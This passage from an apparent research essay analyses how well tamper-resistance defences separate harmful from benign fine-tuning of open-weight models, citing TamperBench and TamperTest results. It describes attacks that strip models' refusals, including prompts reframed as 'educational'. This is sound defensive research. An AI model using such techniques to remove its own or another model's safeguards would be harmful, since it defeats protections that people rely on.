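These methods use a trusted classifier to decide what a released model knows, but the classifier doesn't control what users teach the model afterwards. The same is true of SafeGrad and data screening. Their results are evidence that a company can catch much harmful training on its own machines, but they don't show whether released weights can do so on someone else's.

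## What the degree of separation implies for the trade-off

A developer can use direction, curvature, subject or individual examples to help separate harmful training from benign training, but none of them separates the two completely once the weights are public. So it matters how much separation a developer needs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, treats this as a yes-or-no question of whether any method restricts harmful fine-tuning while still allowing benign fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues ask for a balance between the two, which is more useful here because an imperfect defence may still be worth having.

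### Selectivity and its limit

Selectivity, the ratio of the harmful slowdown to the benign one, measures that balance:

selectivity = (harmful steps with defence / harmful steps without) / (benign steps with defence / benign steps without).

A defence's selectivity is the factor by which it increases the number of steps a model needs to reach a chosen score in harmful fine-tuning, divided by the same factor for benign fine-tuning. If a defence raises the harmful count from 20 steps to 400 and the benign count from 100 to 125, its selectivity is 20/1.25, or 16. Each run should use its best learning rate, since TAR's apparent resistance depended heavily on that setting.

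For a defence that damps harmful directions, the earlier formula gives the selectivity directly. If the defence cuts harmful progress to a fraction s, it slows harmful training 1/s times and benign training 1/[1 − (1 − s)ρ] times, where ρ is the overlap. Dividing gives

selectivity = (1 − ρ)/s + ρ.

As s approaches zero, harmful training slows without limit, but the benign slowdown never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ).

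| Overlap ρ | Benign slowdown when harmful training is 10 times slower | Benign slowdown when harmful training is 100 times slower | Most that benign training can slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.81 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

An overlap of 0.81 corresponds to a cosine of 0.9, which most people would call nearly the same direction. At that overlap, a developer could still in principle slow harmful training a thousandfold while slowing benign training only about fivefold. Overlap alone forces both to slow equally only when ρ is exactly 1.

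A high ratio doesn't guarantee that a defence is useful, though. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* reports a similar ratio for condition numbers. In the house-price test, one rival method made the harmful task only 1.5 times worse conditioned but scored about 93, because it made the benign task much better conditioned. Another method made the harmful task seven times worse but scored only 2, because it also made the benign task 3.5 times worse. Researchers should therefore report both slowdowns as well as the ratio.

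The trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* is also stricter than a requirement of high selectivity. A defence that slows harmful training a thousandfold and benign training tenfold has a selectivity of 100, but it fails trainability, which requires benign training to take about as many steps as before.

### Why real models may do worse or better

The limit of 1/(1 − ρ) describes progress per step, but a user cares about the whole run. In the earlier example, ρ is 0.04 and the benign loss curves equally in all directions. If the defence blocks the harmful directions completely, removing 90% of the benign loss takes 1.2 times as long as it would without the defence, removing 95% takes 1.5 times as long, and the user can never remove the last 4%. For a demanding task, a defence that barely slows progress at the first step could prevent the user from gaining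 the last few points of accuracy.

Harmful training may use many directions. The ten in the earlier example raise ρ to 0.4 and the limit to about 1.7, and twenty would raise them to 0.8 and 5. The benign gradient may also change direction during the run. If ρ is 0.04 for the first half of a normal run and 0.81 for the second, complete blocking makes the run about three times as long. Based on the starting value alone, we would expect it to be only 4% longer.

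So far the calculation has assumed that the defence catches the whole harmful gradient. Let ρ_h be the share of the harmful gradient's squared length that lies in the damped directions. By the same algebra, the defence can slow harmful training at most 1/(1 − ρ_h) times, however strong the damping is. If 1% of the squared length escapes, the most a developer can achieve is a hundredfold slowdown. With complete blocking,

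selectivity = (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ_h).

I expect the real trade-off to arise when a developer tries to damp the last 1% of the harmful gradient. That means damping more directions, and each extra direction can weaken benign users' updates a little more.

A large model usually has many ways to learn a task, so a benign user whose usual directions are blocked may find others, as an attacker may. Results from image classifiers with better-conditioned benign tasks suggest that a defence can also speed up benign training. The formula doesn't apply to filtering or self-destruction, which don't work by damping directions.

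### Average and worst-case separation

Researchers usually test a defence on a few standard datasets, such as BeaverTails for harmful training and Alpaca for benign. These tests measure how well the defence separates those datasets, but an attacker can choose others. If a defence catches 99% of the squared length of the BeaverTails gradient, it could slow training on that dataset by up to a hundredfold. If the attacker finds other harmful data for which it catches only half, the slowdown is at most twofold. Rosati and colleagues make the same distinction for guarantees. Unlike a guarantee against one specified attack, a guarantee against a family of attacks can be no stronger than the fastest attack in that family allows.

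An attacker has more freedom in choosing data than a benign user, because the attacker needs only one dataset that works, while the benign user has to train on data that teaches the task.

Repackaging the same data can make an attack stronger. In TamperBench, a test suite by Hossain and colleagues, one attack adds a request for uncensored answers in an "educational context" to each harmful prompt and starts each answer with a warning that it might be harmful. Its examples come from the same collection as those in the plain attacks, yet it produced the most harmful model in 14 of 21 cases. Casper and colleagues suggest training defences against a wider range of attacks, since existing methods each train against a narrow class, but training can't cover every dataset an attacker might assemble.

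Perfect worst-case separation is impossible. If someone replaces the examples in a harmful dataset of 1,000 with harmless ones, one at a time, the developer must at some point start calling the dataset benign. The datasets just before and after that point differ by a single example and have almost the same gradient. A defence that acts through the gradient will slow both by almost the same factor, so its selectivity between them is close to 1. A developer can only hope for high selectivity between clearly harmful and clearly benign data, with a margin in between where the defence also slows some legitimate users' fine-tuning.

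### Accidents, casual misuse and determined attacks

The required width of that margin depends on whom the defence is meant to stop. Rosati and colleagues separate accidental misuse from motivated attackers. Attackers are worth dividing further, because a funded team is much harder to stop than someone following an online recipe.

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals by accident, the harmful and benign parts of the updates come from the same run. For example, a hospital trains a model on discharge notes, and part of each update happens to weaken the model's refusals. The defence has to damp that part and leave the rest alone. This should be the easiest case, since the hospital isn't searching for weak points and slowing the harmful change tenfold might be enough to protect the model until training ends. The tiny cosines that He and colleagues measured also suggest that the defence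 would interfere little with benign training.

TamperBench offers some support for treating accidents separately from attacks. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless text from books, then rated the harmfulness of their later answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35, and a version with a defence called CRL averaged 0.26. Under deliberate attacks, both averaged 0.85, so CRL helped only against accidents, and only a little. The accident scores are probably higher than a hospital would see, because the researchers searched for the training settings that did the most damage.

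A casual attacker runs a published script and gives up if it fails. Earlier estimates put the compute cost of one long fine-tuning attack on a 7-billion-parameter model at about $50, so a hundredfold slowdown would raise it to $5,000. That would deter many people, but a slowdown that large requires the defence to remove at least 99% of the harmful gradient for every common attack recipe.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Tuning Booster's settings against this attack lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength attacks, every version of the defences they tuned still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Resistance to casual misuse may be achievable for some models, but it lasts only until someone more capable posts better attack settings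 or an unlocked copy.

To put the same $50 run out of reach of an attacker with $1 million to spend, a defence would have to make it 20,000 times more expensive. It could then let through no more than 0.005% of the harmful gradient's squared length, even with the best data and settings the attacker can find. No published measurement suggests that any defence can come close. If a model's capabilities would be dangerous in the hands of such an attacker, a developer shouldn't rely on selective damping to make the release safe.

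### What TamperBench and TamperTest measure

TamperBench is one of two recent test suites that compare defences under common conditions. Its attacks succeeded against every model in the main tests, and models with 32 and 70 billion weights resisted no better in preliminary tests. TamperBench also reports scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

TAR had the clearest effect among the released defended models. It lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often failed to give the letter of its answer, but it still scored only 24% when a language model graded the content of its answers instead.

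Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing among ten options. Deliberate attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70. Four other defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models.

These scores measure what a defended model can do before it learns anything new, which is the stability condition from the first section, but they give little information about trainability. The T-Vaccine paper evaluates its method by how well models perform after benign fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues note that the method may not have been designed to do well before that. TamperBench does include benign fine-tuning, but only to test whether it weakens refusals. It doesn't report how quickly the defended models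 learn the benign material.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, follow a model through a harmful training run instead of looking only at the ends. They train for 500 steps and test the model every 100. Safety is the model's error rate on questions about hazardous biology, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and add up the results over the run:

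tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt.

The published scores are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the run. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and the safety of each drops suddenly from 0.75 to 0.35, at step 50 for one and step 400 for the other. Their average scores are 0.23 and 0.40, even though they start and finish with the same capability and safety.

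TAR came last of the eleven models tested, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. It averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability. The safety score means it answered about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests it often failed to give a valid answer, which would fit the missing letters in TamperBench.

The best defended Llama model scored 0.321, and the undefended comparison model scored 0.316. The defended model was Llama 3 with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states during safety training. The undefended model was Llama 3.1. Each test had only 100 questions, so such a small difference means very little.

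Dahlgren and Muhamed don't report any benign training runs, so their measure can't show how selective a defence is either. A defence that stopped a model's weights from moving at all would score well, because safety and capability would stay at their starting values for all 500 steps, but nobody could fine-tune the model for anything.

Both suites give reasons to doubt that current defences resist attackers, but they don't measure how much benign learning we would have to give up for a better defence. They could fill this gap by also counting training steps on benign tasks.

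### Who pays when separation is partial

A small average slowdown for benign projects can hide a large slowdown for a few of them. Suppose a defence slows harmful training a hundredfold, and there are 1,000 legitimate projects. Of these, 950 have an overlap of 0.01 with the blocked behaviour, 40 have an overlap of 0.25 and ten have an overlap of 0.9. By the formula, the defence slows the first group by 1%, the second by about a third and the last ninefold, but the average slowdown is only about 10%.

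The ten projects are likely to be those closest to the harm, such as vaccine research when the defence targets virology training, or finding and patching software flaws when it targets hacking. Casper and colleagues list the cybersecurity case as an open problem because offensive and defensive skills are so closely intertwined. Slowing these users is a particular loss because some of them work on protection against the harm that worries the developer. They also have the most reason to break the defence and share an unlocked copy, and often have the skill to do it.

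A developer who checks only general knowledge may learn little about how a defence affects a model's usefulness to biologists. Hossain and colleagues compared how scores changed across 48 combinations of model and attack. When scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell by at least a tenth, scores on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and instruction-following usually did too. Changes in scores on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, showed no correlation with changes in MMLU-Pro scores.

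For dual-use abilities, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests checking who the user is, for example by requiring proof that they are a certified cybersecurity expert. The paper describes such schemes as hypothetical, and they would require a company to control access to the model. A developer could release the defended weights publicly and host an undefended version on its own servers for the affected researchers. That would help a vaccine group that can use a hosted service, but not one that needs to keep its data on its own machines.

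Casper and colleagues also discuss releasing models in stages, offering limited access or a fine-tuning service before making the weights public. They present this mainly as a way to spot misuse and improve safeguards. A developer could use the same period to invite virologists and security researchers to fine-tune the defended model and an undefended copy on their own tasks, and compare how many steps each model needs. If the defence slowed their fine-tuning ninefold, the developer could still change it, which would be impossible after release.
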